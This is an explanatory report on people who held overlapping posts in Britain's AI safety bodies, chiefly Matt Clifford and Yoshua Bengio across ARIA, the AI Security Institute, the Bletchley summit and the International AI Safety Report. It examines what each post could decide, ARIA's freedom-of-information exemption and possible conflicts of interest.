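# People with overlapping roles in the UK's AI safety bodies and the Safeguarded AI programme

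## What the bodies do and what each role can decide

Since 2022 the British government has set up or funded several bodies that work on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence, and a few people have held posts in more than one of them at once. The two main cases are Matt Clifford and Yoshua Bengio. Clifford, a technology investor, chaired the research funder ARIA while he helped create what is now the AI Security Institute and prepare the first international AI safety summit. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the International AI Safety Report while he was scientific director of Safeguarded AI, an ARIA programme. Such overlaps may help the bodies work together. They may also do little except let one body benefit from another's reputation, or they may give one person an interest on both sides of a decision. Which of these happened depends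 largely on what each body does and how much each post allows its holder to decide.

### The bodies and the programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if it worked. Ministers modelled it on DARPA, the American defence research agency, and committed £800 million to it in the March 2020 Budget, according to ICO's *Decision notice* (2022), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office, the freedom-of-information regulator. Parliament passed the founding Act in February 2022, and ARIA has existed in law since January 2023, the date on the government's web notice for DSIT's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023). ARIA receives a yearly grant of public money from a sponsoring department, which was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until the government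 abolished it in July 2026. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) reports spending of £152.3 million for the year to March 2026, about five times the previous year's £30.7 million, with 86 staff and 15 programmes. Its chief executive answers to Parliament for the money, and the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, audits the accounts.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models and studies ways to reduce their risks. It began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, relaunched as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November, and took its present name in February 2025. AISI says it was created because responsible action on AI needs technical expertise at the heart of government. It has £66 million a year, by its own account, and more than 100 technical staff. Unlike ARIA, AISI is legally part of a government department.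 DSIT (2026) listed ARIA among its separate public bodies but not AISI, which was then part of DSIT itself. AISI therefore answers to ministers, who can also move it between departments. *Machinery of Government changes*, a government fact sheet, records that the Prime Minister transferred it to the Cabinet Office in July 2026.

The summits are meetings of governments, AI companies and researchers. Britain convened the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and others followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. No permanent organisation runs them. Each host government sets the agenda and pays most of the costs, and the summit declarations are not legally binding. A person who prepares a summit can influence who attends and what they discuss, but has no research funding to award.

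The governments at Bletchley also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it carries and how to manage them. Bengio has chaired it from the start. Britain pays for its secretariat, which sits inside AISI, so the report is tied to AISI whoever chairs it. A panel of experts nominated by some thirty countries and several international organisations comments on drafts, but the chair and the writers decide what goes in.

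Most of these roles connect to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million ARIA programme. Its founding idea was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks another AI system's actions before they take effect. People first build a mathematical model of the setting, such as an electricity grid, and specify precisely what must not happen, such as an overload. The gatekeeper then uses the model to check each proposed action, and allows it only if it can show, to a stated level of confidence, that the limits will hold. ARIA (2024) named grid balancing and clinical trial design as possible uses. ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* explains that the agency divided the work into technical areas, each with its own aim and budget. ARIA has since changed the programme's course, and its page *Safeguarded AI* now features eight projects, worth £22 million, that test whether AI can help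 produce proofs for widely used software and hardware.

### ARIA's independence and its exemption from freedom of information

The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* firmly protects ARIA's independence, though more narrowly than people tend to assume. The agency is not a servant or agent of the Crown, and ministers may give it orders only where they think national security requires it. They cannot dissolve it before February 2032, ten years after the Act. Ministers chose the first chief executive, but the chair appoints later ones, and a minister can block an appointment only on national-security grounds.

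Ministers kept other powers over ARIA. They appoint the chair and nearly all the other non-executive members, who must form a majority of the board, and they can remove them on any grounds they consider appropriate. They can also attach conditions to ARIA's grant and demand information from it. The Act does not forbid ministers to press for a particular programme. The promise that ARIA, not ministers, sets the portfolio comes from a separate document, DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), which both parties accepted conveys no legal powers or responsibilities. So the law protects ARIA from most direct orders, but its freedom to choose programmes depends partly on people respecting that agreement. If the chair also advises the Prime Minister on AI, the overlap matters because one person then has a role on both sides of the agreement.

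Parliament also left ARIA outside the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets anyone ask a public authority for the records it holds. It seems to have done this by not adding ARIA to the authorities that the 2000 Act covers. The explanatory notes to the *Advanced Research And Invention Agency Act 2022* go through the Act provision by provision, and none of the provisions exempts ARIA from the 2000 Act. Several of them, on income tax, data protection and enterprise law, treat ARIA in the same way as a body that counts as a "public authority" under the 2000 Act, which would be pointless if ARIA already counted as one. DSIT and ARIA confirm in their framework agreement that the agency is exempt.

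The government said it exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act because the agency would be small, with little administrative capacity, and requests would burden it. Peers who wanted to bring ARIA under the Act lost a vote in the House of Lords by 126 to 134. The ICO was unconvinced by the comparison with DARPA, which ministers often cited as their model, because DARPA has always been subject to the equivalent American law.

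ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act but still releases some information. It has committed to publishing the names of those who receive its programme funding, except where national security makes a name sensitive, as well as the regional spread of the money and its larger operating costs. It must also answer requests under the separate Environmental Information Regulations, and it publishes its replies, according to Hansard's *ARIA* (2025), a record of questions in the Lords. The public can ask ARIA's sponsoring department for any information it holds about the agency, but ARIA need not send the department anything extra to satisfy the request. AISI is part of a government department and has no such exemption, though departments can refuse requests on several grounds, including national security and policy-making.

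### What each role can decide

The chair of ARIA has more power over people than over projects. The chair appoints the executive members, including the chief executive, after consulting the other non-executives, and sets the executives' pay with the minister's consent. Under the framework agreement, the chair also decides the board's priorities and is the normal channel between the board and the Secretary of State. The agreement also requires the chair to make sure that ARIA has a robust conflict-of-interest policy, which is awkward when the conflict may be the chair's own.

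Nothing in the Act lets ARIA's chair award a grant alone. In law ARIA consists of its members, the executives and non-executives who make up the board, so they hold the power to fund research together until they delegate it. The chair is one of at most twelve members. In his letter in ARIA's latest annual report, Clifford described the board's task as keeping up the agency's appetite for risk while scrutinising how and why it uses its funds. A chair with views about AI safety could still influence a programme through appointments, questions at the board or general encouragement.

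The programme director has far more say over where a programme's money goes. ARIA hires scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs as directors and gives them "the resources and autonomy to design and run ambitious programmes". David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad", designed Safeguarded AI and was its first director. He set out the case for it in a founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, and met shortlisted applicants in an early funding round before the final selection. ARIA's page for the programme now lists Nora Ammann as director. Directors have some limits on their freedom, since ARIA has introduced yearly evaluations of its programmes and its deputy chief executive oversees the portfolio. Even so, the director is probably the person best placed to steer Safeguarded AI's money towards or away from work that AISI needs.

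Bengio's post has a similar title but much less formal power. As scientific director from August 2024, he gave the programme scientific advice. The 2022 Act did not create the post, so any authority it has comes from ARIA. Under the Act, ARIA may delegate its functions only to its members, authorised staff, or committees, which can include outsiders. Unless ARIA gave him one of those positions, he could recommend a project but not formally approve it. He may have had more influence informally. A programme director who recruits one of the most cited scientists in the field as an adviser is unlikely to ignore his advice, which can shape a funding call long before anyone signs a grant.

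At AISI, Bengio sits on an advisory board alongside specialists in national security and machine learning. Its members have no vote on spending. As DSIT described in July 2026, authority over money in a department runs from the permanent secretary, the senior official who answers to Parliament for its spending, down through directors general and directors. Outside advisers are not part of that chain. Ian Hogarth, an investor, chairs AISI, but no statute gives him anything like the ARIA chair's powers over appointments. The government announced AISI's vice-chair in September 2026, in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

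The chair of the International AI Safety Report awards no grants but influences policy through the report's contents. The chair and the writers decide which lines of research it covers, how much space each receives and how confident the wording is. Officials in many countries read the report as a statement of where the science stands. A favourable paragraph about a new research approach can greatly help the people working on it, including people the chair advises elsewhere.

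### How to tell coordination from shared credibility

If one person holds posts at both ARIA and AISI, the overlap might change what one of the bodies does, or only how outsiders see them. *Coordination* here means a traceable effect of one body on the other: joint funding, shared work or staff, or a decision that one body changed because of the other's findings. For example, ARIA might drop a line of research and explain that AISI's tests had made it less urgent. *Shared credibility* means that one body gains standing from a person's role in the other, without any such effect. The usual sign is a biography or press release that only mentions the person's other posts.

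A conflict of interest can exist whether a shared appointment leads to real joint work or is purely symbolic. It arises when a person takes part in a decision for one body while having a stake in the outcome through another post or a private holding. It doesn't require bad behaviour. A conflicted person might approve a joint project that turns out to be excellent, and someone with a symbolic post might still have to judge work they have lent their name to. The usual remedy is recusal, which means withdrawing from the discussion or the decision. But someone who withdraws whenever the other body comes up can do little to connect the two, so careful handling of conflicts should reduce the coordination that runs through the shared person.

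Even clear coordination between the two bodies may have nothing to do with the overlap. ARIA's annual report records that it signed a collaboration agreement with AISI in July 2025. But the same department then housed AISI and sponsored ARIA, and the framework agreement had already encouraged ARIA to work closely with other research bodies and left it free to make agreements with them as it saw fit. Officials on both sides could have arranged the collaboration without help from a shared chair or adviser. Crediting the overlap would require some sign that the person took part, or at least that the timing and the powers of the post fit. There is also a reason to expect less joint work than the common subject suggests. One of ARIA's criteria for a programme is that the result is unlikely to come about without ARIA, which gives its directors a reason to choose research that a body like AISI is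 not already doing.

Missing traces are harder to interpret, because people who hold two posts can pass on a finding or a warning in conversation, and conversations rarely reach the public record. Nobody can use freedom-of-information law to request emails from ARIA. Where the law does apply, it can be slow. In May 2021 a member of the public asked the business department, then ARIA's sponsor, for the evidence behind ARIA's exemption. The department refused in June and again in September. The Information Commissioner ordered it to disclose the evidence in April 2022, two months after the ARIA Act had passed.

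Finding no public record is much stronger evidence against joint funding than against private influence, because joint funding is more likely to leave a record. ARIA publishes the names of its grant recipients, and its accounts are audited. As an illustration, suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that two bodies exchanged advice through a shared person. If only one such exchange in ten becomes public, finding no record should lower that estimate to about 47%. If the starting estimate for a joint grant is also 50%, but nine such grants in ten would show up, finding none should lower it to about 9%.

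## Who has held roles in more than one body

Official records and the bodies' own pages show only two people, Matt Clifford and Yoshua Bengio, with posts in more than one of ARIA's board, Safeguarded AI, AISI, the summits and the International AI Safety Report. A few others come close, either by combining a post in one of these bodies with a job elsewhere in government or by working for one body on matters that concern another. Their cases help show how much the connections depend on Clifford and Bengio.

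### The dated roles

Most of Clifford's dates come from the UK government's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025), a register of his appointments and private holdings. A ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, gives his first day at ARIA. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026) reported that Clifford would stay until 6 November 2026. The evidence for Bengio's seat at the AI Security Institute (AISI) is the institute's *About* page as of June 2026, which gives no start date.

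The table labels a post "decisions" if the holder could make decisions for the body, alone or with colleagues, and "advice" if the holder could only make recommendations. Each entry ends with the post's status in December 2026.

| Person | ARIA's board | Safeguarded AI | AISI | Summits | The report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford | Chair, 15 August 2022 to 6 November 2026. Decisions, shared with the board. Ended. | No documented post | Advisory board member from 3 November 2023, with the title of vice-chair by 2025; end date unknown. Advice. Probably ended. | Prime Minister's Representative to the Bletchley summit, 1 August to 2 November 2023. Influence over preparations, no research money. Ended. | No documented post |
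| Yoshua Bengio | No documented post | Scientific director from August 2024; end date unknown. Advice. Status unclear. | Advisory board member; on AISI's page in June 2026. Advice. Probably current. | No documented post | Chair since the governments at Bletchley commissioned it in November 2023. Decisions about the text, no research money. Probably current. |

Bengio's status at Safeguarded AI is unclear because the programme's page did not name him in late November 2026. The page did list another adviser, so his absence may mean he had stepped back, but this is weak evidence because organisations often leave outside advisers off their team pages.

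The end of Clifford's time at AISI is harder to date. In February 2025 the government's register listed his seat on the advisory board as ongoing and also called him AISI's vice-chair. London Tech Week's *Matt Clifford CBE*, a speaker biography online in June 2026, also described him as vice-chair of the advisory board. But it used the name "AI Safety Institute", which the government had dropped sixteen months earlier, so the organisers may have reused an old text. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced Jade Leung as AISI's vice-chair, which suggests Clifford no longer had the title by then. His time at AISI therefore overlapped with his time as ARIA's chair for at least fifteen months, and perhaps for almost three years.

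Official records can also show plans that later changed. The register listed Clifford's term as the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser as January 2025 to January 2026, but he left at the end of July 2025 (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). The accounts ARIA laid before Parliament in July 2026 gave August 2030 as the end of his term as chair. He announced his resignation less than two months after they were laid.

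### Jade Leung and the Prime Minister's office

Leung was AISI's chief technology officer when she succeeded Clifford as the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*, she would report directly to both the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. She kept her job at AISI and split her time between the two roles. She has no documented post at ARIA.

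The change of adviser weakened ARIA's connection to Downing Street and strengthened AISI's. From January to July 2025, Clifford advised the Prime Minister while chairing ARIA and sitting on AISI's advisory board, so he could draw on knowledge of both bodies. His successor, Leung, knew AISI as a senior member of its staff, but ARIA no longer had its chair in the adviser's post.

Leung could still have influenced ARIA indirectly, because she reported to the Secretary of State, who headed ARIA's sponsoring department. If she had thought Safeguarded AI was duplicating AISI's work or missing something AISI needed, she could have told the Secretary of State, though ARIA would still have chosen its own programmes.

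It is unconfirmed whether Leung kept the adviser's post after the change of Prime Minister in July 2026. AISI still listed her in the post in June. The government abolished DSIT the following month, so one of the two people she originally reported to no longer held the same office. Her appointment as vice-chair in September shows she was still involved in AISI's leadership, but not whether she was also advising the new Prime Minister.

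### The Government Chief Scientific Adviser

The Government Chief Scientific Adviser automatically sits on ARIA's board. ARIA's *Our Board* listed Dame Angela McLean, the adviser since April 2023, as an "ex officio" director in November 2024. She is the only non-executive director whose term has no end date in ARIA's latest accounts.

Her predecessor's case shows that the seat on ARIA's board belongs to the office of Government Chief Scientific Adviser. Sir Patrick Vallance had left that office by June 2023, when the science secretary, Chloe Smith, formally appointed him to continue on the board, according to the UK government's *Sir Patrick Vallance to continue serving on ARIA Board*. He would presumably not have needed a new appointment if the original seat had been his personally.

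McLean takes part in the ARIA board's decisions, so she has more formal power over ARIA than Bengio has as a scientific adviser to one programme. But she attended only two of the board's four regular meetings in the year to March 2026, and ARIA paid her no fee. She has no documented post at AISI, at the summits or on the report. Her seat connects ARIA to the government's scientific advisers in general, and any link to AISI would have to come from her other work.

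Ordinary officials may have provided a more regular link. Alex Jones, DSIT's director general for science, innovation and growth, attended three of the same four meetings as an observer. AISI was part of DSIT throughout that year. Jones's title suggests more responsibility for science funding than for AI testing, but a colleague in the department could have passed on a concern from AISI to Jones without anyone holding two posts.

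The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists Chris Johnson as the British nominee to its expert panel. Johnson, a different scientific adviser with a similar title, was chief scientific adviser in DSIT. His department had responsibilities for both AISI and ARIA, but he had no documented post in either.

The July 2025 list of the panel that advised Bengio on the report's content names 31 people, none of them as a representative of ARIA or AISI. The other two of the panel's 33 seats did not yet have a nominee. Britain nominated a departmental scientist rather than someone from ARIA. Governments could apparently choose people from research funders, since Ireland nominated the deputy director general of Research Ireland, its national funding agency.

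### People with posts on only one side

Nora Ammann has had a large say in Safeguarded AI but has no documented post at AISI. She was the programme's technical specialist from before its launch, and ARIA later acknowledged that she had effectively been running it alongside its first director, David Dalrymple. She had succeeded him by the end of April 2026. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that programme directors usually serve for three years, with a possible two-year extension. Directors set technical goals for the teams they fund and can redirect work or cut projects that are not succeeding.

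Those powers make Ammann an obvious person to represent ARIA when AISI launches work related to the programme. Speaking at such a launch would not by itself count as a second post, even if it followed months of joint preparation, because a guest speaker has no part in the host's decisions.

Dalrymple also appears to belong only on ARIA's side. He led Safeguarded AI for almost three years and then became its technical adviser. AISI does not list him among its leaders, and he is not on the report's expert panel. However, AISI's page names only Bengio as an example of its advisory board members, so Dalrymple or someone else at ARIA could also be on the board.

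Ian Hogarth chairs AISI, and Geoffrey Irving is its chief scientist. Neither appears among ARIA's directors in November 2024, in its accounts for 2025–26, or on its website in December 2026. Nor is either among the outside advisers listed in the accounts and on the website. This is fairly good evidence that they had no senior role at ARIA, since a public body has little reason to hide the name of a director or a prominent adviser. It is weaker evidence against informal contact, such as reading a draft proposal for a colleague.

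The two bodies draw on people from some of the same companies. Sir Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, advises ARIA, and Max Jaderberg, a former DeepMind researcher, sits on its board. Irving and AISI's research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and the University of Oxford. People who once worked at the same company may find it easier to ask each other for help, but this gives them no authority in each other's current organisations.

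### Staff moves and secondments

Secondments could connect ARIA and AISI more closely than a shared adviser does. In a secondment, an employer lends staff to another organisation, usually for a fixed period. Someone who spent a year on AISI's technical team before joining Safeguarded AI would know which tests had failed and which problems AISI's researchers considered urgent. An adviser who attends occasional meetings would probably learn much less.

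ARIA's accounts show the equivalent of 3.3 full-time secondees on 31 March 2026, about 4% of its workforce, compared with 3.8 a year earlier. ARIA did not say which organisations had lent them. At most a few could have come from AISI, and probably not all of them did, because ARIA also funds neurotechnology, robotics and climate research.

Those figures cover only people lent to ARIA, so they would exclude anyone ARIA lent to AISI. They would also exclude a researcher who resigned from AISI to take a job at ARIA, because that person would count as an ordinary employee. ARIA's staff turnover was 17.3% in 2025–26, including people whose contracts or secondments had ended, but the accounts do not list where leavers went.

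The programme's own page has biographies of four people: Dalrymple, science and technology lead Agustín Martínez Suñé, and two people who handle operations. None lists a job at AISI. Martínez Suñé came from a research post at Oxford. The biographies are short and cover only the current team, so they cannot show where former members went or what a brief secondment might have involved.

### How many overlaps involve money

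Clifford and Bengio account for all six posts in the table. Clifford had the power to make decisions as chair of ARIA, as did Bengio as chair of the report. Bengio's place at Safeguarded AI and both men's seats on AISI's advisory board were only advisory. Clifford's summit post does not fit clearly into either group, because he could shape the preparations but did not have the final say over what governments agreed.

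Clifford's post at ARIA overlapped with his summit post and then with his seat at AISI. By the official dates, the summit post ended the day before the AISI seat began. Bengio's roles as chair of the report, adviser to Safeguarded AI and member of AISI's advisory board all overlapped.

Only Clifford's two pairs of roles included power over research money, and in both cases the money was ARIA's. AISI has at least £15 million for research grants, but its advisory board does not vote on spending. So neither Clifford nor Bengio had formal power over both ARIA's funds and AISI's grants, and a joint grant would have needed someone else's approval on at least one side.

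Clifford's control over ARIA's spending on particular projects was also fairly indirect. The board agrees the agency's annual plan and risk appetite, then delegates work through the chief executive to the executive committee and the programme directors. In 2025–26 its meetings covered programme updates and budgets, and Clifford attended all four, so he had regular chances to question Safeguarded AI's progress. The programme's director, who controlled its spending much more closely, had no documented post at AISI.

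Among the people who hold these offices, only Clifford and Bengio have documented posts in at least two of the five places. A wider count might include more links, because a researcher could help write the report while receiving an ARIA grant, or move from one body's staff to the other's. Such links could matter a good deal for the research, but a grant-holder or a junior employee would seldom have the authority to commit either body to a joint decision.

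The overlap had shrunk by December 2026. AISI had moved to the Cabinet Office, while the business and science secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had asked Clifford to stay at ARIA for two months while the government looked for a successor. The two bodies therefore no longer seem to share a department. ARIA's *Our team* still described a board with seven non-executive directors but named only six, none of them as chair. Of the people with documented posts at both ARIA and AISI, only Bengio might still have held both, and both were only advisory.

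## 2022 to 2023: ARIA's chair helps to build the Taskforce and the summit

Matt Clifford became ARIA's first chair in August 2022, before the Frontier AI Taskforce or the Bletchley summit existed. By November 2023, while still chairing ARIA, he had helped design the Taskforce, prepared the summit and joined AISI's advisory board. In the same period ARIA hired David Dalrymple, who began work on what became Safeguarded AI. The Taskforce and the summit clearly helped each other, and officials met the future chair of the International AI Safety Report through the Taskforce's advisory board. It is much less clear that any of this affected ARIA's choice of programme.

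### From ARIA's board to the Taskforce

Clifford's first post was mostly about governance. According to the UK government's July 2022 press release, *Innovation heavyweights appointed to lead new Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, the chief executive, Ilan Gur, would set ARIA's agenda, direct its first funding and recruit its programme directors. Clifford would support Gur and oversee the agency's governance. He was also running Entrepreneur First, an investment company he had co-founded to help people find business partners and start technology companies. ARIA was legally established in January 2023 and spent its first months looking for programme directors.

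Ministers had meanwhile come to see AI as urgent. In April 2023 the government committed £100 million to a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic came to Downing Street to discuss AI with the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak (Perrigo, 2025, *Ground zero for AI safety*).

Clifford helped to design the Taskforce that spring, according to TIME's *Matt Clifford* (2024). On his own website, he says he "led the design work". Neither account specifies which features were his idea. Ministers modelled the Taskforce on the one that had secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines, with an outside chair who had the authority to make decisions quickly. Ian Hogarth took that post in June 2023. He reported directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, and agreed to sell his personal holdings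 in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

Ministers wanted both ARIA and the Taskforce to work like start-ups, with little bureaucracy and outside experts in charge. The government had planned ARIA that way before it appointed Clifford, who had spent more than a decade working with start-ups. He probably shared a view that was already popular in government, though he may have contributed to the resemblance between the two bodies. The Taskforce had less freedom than ARIA because it followed DSIT's rules on spending and conflicts of interest.

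### The Taskforce's first advisory board

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named its first seven advisers in a progress report on 7 September 2023. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano were AI researchers, and Christiano had run a team at OpenAI that tried to make language models act as people intend. Three others held national security posts: Anne Keast-Butler, director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, advised on the use of AI in front-line services. The seventh, Clifford, was vice-chair.

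The Taskforce presented Clifford's appointment as a sign of how well Britain was coordinating its work on frontier AI (the most advanced systems), citing the Taskforce itself and the summit as examples. It mentioned ARIA only as one of Clifford's other jobs, and did not include it among the first outside partners it announced.

One of those partners was Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm. Heidy Khlaaf, who was to lead its work for the Taskforce, specialised in specifying what safety-critical software must do and verifying that it does. Safeguarded AI would later need similar skills, but in September 2023 ARIA had no programme in the area, and the Taskforce had to produce results for a summit eight weeks away. The Taskforce may have gained some standing from having ARIA's chair on its advisory board, but the progress report describes no joint work with ARIA.

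The UK government's dates understate how much Clifford's posts overlapped. They start his AISI seat in November 2023, after his summit post had ended, but ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2023) lists him as already vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board on 8 September. The November date therefore probably marks the Taskforce's relaunch as AISI. For about two months, he held the Taskforce post while chairing ARIA and representing the Prime Minister in the summit preparations.

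### Preparing the summit

Clifford shared the summit job with Jonathan Black, a civil servant on leave at a university, and took a sabbatical from Entrepreneur First to do it. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said their experience and expertise made them perfectly placed to prepare the talks, Michael Edgar reported for the technology site DIGIT.

Clifford described the work on the summit to MPs on 8 November, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). The summit team spoke to American officials weekly and then daily, and spent a lot of time with the European Commission. Clifford also worked with the Chinese government. On the second day, ministers from every country at the summit, including China, met to discuss a shared scientific report. Sunak chaired a separate meeting of a smaller group of friendly governments about testing AI models before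 release, and nine AI companies joined the resulting agreement. Clifford said the organisers had never planned to include China in that meeting, because it concerned security cooperation and Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad.

Clifford listed four main results. All 28 countries at the summit signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI and agreed to produce the report. South Korea and France agreed to host further summits. The companies agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks, though Clifford acknowledged that they could in theory abandon this agreement the next day.

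Taskforce researchers opened the summit's roundtables by presenting their early findings. In one demonstration, an AI system gave less ambitious advice when the user's words suggested a working-class background. Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official who appeared beside Clifford, said the Taskforce's work had driven the discussions, though much of it had not been through peer review.

This cooperation is harder to credit to Clifford's two posts. In June, six weeks before he officially became the Prime Minister's representative, the government had announced that the Taskforce would do safety research in the run-up to the summit. DSIT officials also worked on both the Taskforce and the summit. Clifford may have made the cooperation easier, and his design work in the spring may have contributed to the plan, but the government had other ways of connecting the two.

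Clifford told the MPs that his last day would be that Friday, 10 November, eight days after the official end date. He also said he had arrived in the department ten weeks earlier, in late August rather than on 1 August, so the official dates may be approximate. Dawn Butler, one of the MPs, asked why he was not going to work for AISI. He said he had to go back to his company's shareholders, but would support the institute in any way consistent with his responsibilities to them.

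Later in the hearing he said he was in his last three days in public life. In fact he was still chairing ARIA, and his seat on AISI's advisory board had officially begun five days earlier. The committee's chair had introduced him as chair of ARIA, but the MPs asked him nothing about the agency.

### How the government came to commission Bengio

The British government chose Bengio to chair the scientific report, and the other governments at Bletchley agreed to support the work, according to *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, an announcement from Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. Bengio said in the announcement that the UK government had appointed him. He was to make no policy recommendations and to publish before the next summit.

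The Taskforce's advisory board had given officials a chance to work with Yoshua Bengio. Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the board "was how we got to know" him. Clifford called persuading him an achievement for Britain. The organisers wanted Bengio partly because he saw the urgency and felt able to commit to finishing by the next summit, only six months away. They worried that a United Nations process would take too long.

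Clifford's account suggests that officials approached Bengio directly. Neither Clifford nor Mian described a competition, named another candidate or said who made the final decision. Clifford was well placed to influence it, since he was leading the summit negotiations and was vice-chair of the board Bengio sat on. But when he said "we" wanted Bengio, he could have meant the summit team, the department or the whole government.

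Bengio's seat on the Taskforce's board had the clearest effect of any link between the bodies in 2023. He was an adviser with no control over money, and he became chair of an international report partly through contacts he made on the board. Officials would surely have known of him anyway, because he had won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, but the board probably helped them judge whether he would work well with civil servants on a tight deadline.

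Choosing him this way was quick, but the report needed the trust of many governments, and Britain had picked someone who already advised its own Taskforce. The organisers reduced this problem by asking each country to nominate experts to the report's panel, and by asking for people without big commercial interests. Britain still supplied the secretariat. Clifford cautiously compared the project to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, although that body's member governments elect its chair.

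### ARIA hires Dalrymple and chooses Safeguarded AI

ARIA recruited Dalrymple while the government was building the Taskforce, and launched Safeguarded AI a few months after the summit.

| Date | Taskforce and summit | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| January to May 2023 | The government commits £100 million to the Taskforce. Clifford helps to design it. | ARIA begins to exist in law and invites applications from programme directors. |
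| June 2023 | Hogarth becomes the Taskforce's chair. | Clifford says in public that ARIA will soon announce its directors. |
| August and September 2023 | Clifford starts his summit post. The Taskforce names its advisory board. | ARIA announces Dalrymple and seven other directors on 11 September. |
| November 2023 | The summit takes place. Britain commissions Bengio. | The directors develop their programmes. |
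| Early 2024 | AISI continues the Taskforce's work. | ARIA launches Safeguarded AI. |

Dalrymple seems to have brought the subject to ARIA himself. ARIA's *Introducing our Programme Directors* (2023) reports that the first question on the application form was what applicants would do if they could direct up to £50 million towards a scientific or technical advance. He had most recently been a research fellow in technical AI safety at Oxford. When ARIA announced its directors, Wonkhe, a higher-education news site, described his area as mathematical approaches to guaranteeing safe and reliable AI.

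ARIA warned that the directors' areas were not yet formal programmes. In the next quarter it defined broad areas of research, including ways to certify that advanced AI systems are safe. According to ARIA's quarterly updates, it launched Safeguarded AI in the quarter after that, which would be the first three months of 2024. It launched Scaling Compute, a programme on new hardware for AI, at the same time. Both of ARIA's first programmes concerned AI, which fits Clifford's interests, but many people without his connections were also excited about AI in 2023.

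The idea behind Safeguarded AI was therefore older than the summit. ARIA had probably also chosen Dalrymple before Clifford began his summit post, because it had finished its selection some time before the autumn announcement. In June 2023 Clifford told an effective altruism conference in London that ARIA's new directors would have much in common with some of the movement's main causes. Effective altruists try to find the most useful ways of doing good, and many consider an AI catastrophe one of the most important risks to reduce. His remark suggests that he already knew who the likely directors were and expected the audience to approve, but it does not show that he chose them.

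If Clifford did help the programme, he could have done so when ARIA selected its directors. ARIA picked eight people from nearly 400 applications, after 66 hours of interviews and a day with the finalists, so it could have favoured a particular subject. But under the terms ministers set in 2022, Gur was responsible for recruitment. In a comment article on the appointments, John Womersley expected the new directors themselves to set the direction of ARIA's research and decide how to fund it.

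Clifford could also have supported the programme when it needed money, since each director had to publish a proposal and gather feedback before ARIA would consider a budget. Board minutes would be better evidence of this than public announcements, because they might record whether he argued for the programme or withdrew from the discussion.

Dalrymple was a more direct link between the Taskforce and the programme. In September 2023 ARIA listed him as an unpaid adviser to the Taskforce, which makes him a possible third case of overlapping posts, after Clifford and Bengio. ARIA marked the entry as subject to change once his contract officially began, so he may have given up the advisory role at that point.

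The register does not record what Dalrymple advised on. He might have told the Taskforce's researchers about mathematical guarantees, or learned from them which risks the government considered most urgent. He was already working on AI safety, so he probably did not get the basic idea for Safeguarded AI from the Taskforce, but advising it could have affected how he developed the idea.

By the autumn of 2023, ARIA's chair, the first director of Safeguarded AI and the programme's future scientific director had all advised the Taskforce, and they had chances to discuss the programme informally. But the order of events and the way ARIA recruited its directors make it more likely that Dalrymple and ARIA's executives chose the programme independently than that they chose it for the Taskforce or the summit.

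### Criticism of Sunak's advisers

Several critics complained in 2023 that Sunak was taking advice on AI from too small a circle, and some objected to the advisers' priorities. Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, thought the attention to existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity, was a dangerous distraction from harms people already faced. Jack Stilgoe, who helped lead a publicly funded programme on responsible AI, worried that a narrow range of interests might capture the Taskforce's agenda. Matthew Gill noted the criticism of the summit's "narrow cast list" in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, published the week before the summit, but he thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead.

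Other critics focused on money. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023), a report by the campaign group The Citizens, pointed out that two co-founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had invested in Entrepreneur First in 2017. Clifford lists Hassabis among the company's backers. The head of a leading AI company had therefore invested in Clifford's business, and Clifford was negotiating with AI companies on Britain's behalf. This gave critics reasonable grounds to ask how the government was handling his interests, though it does not show that he treated DeepMind more favourably than its rivals.

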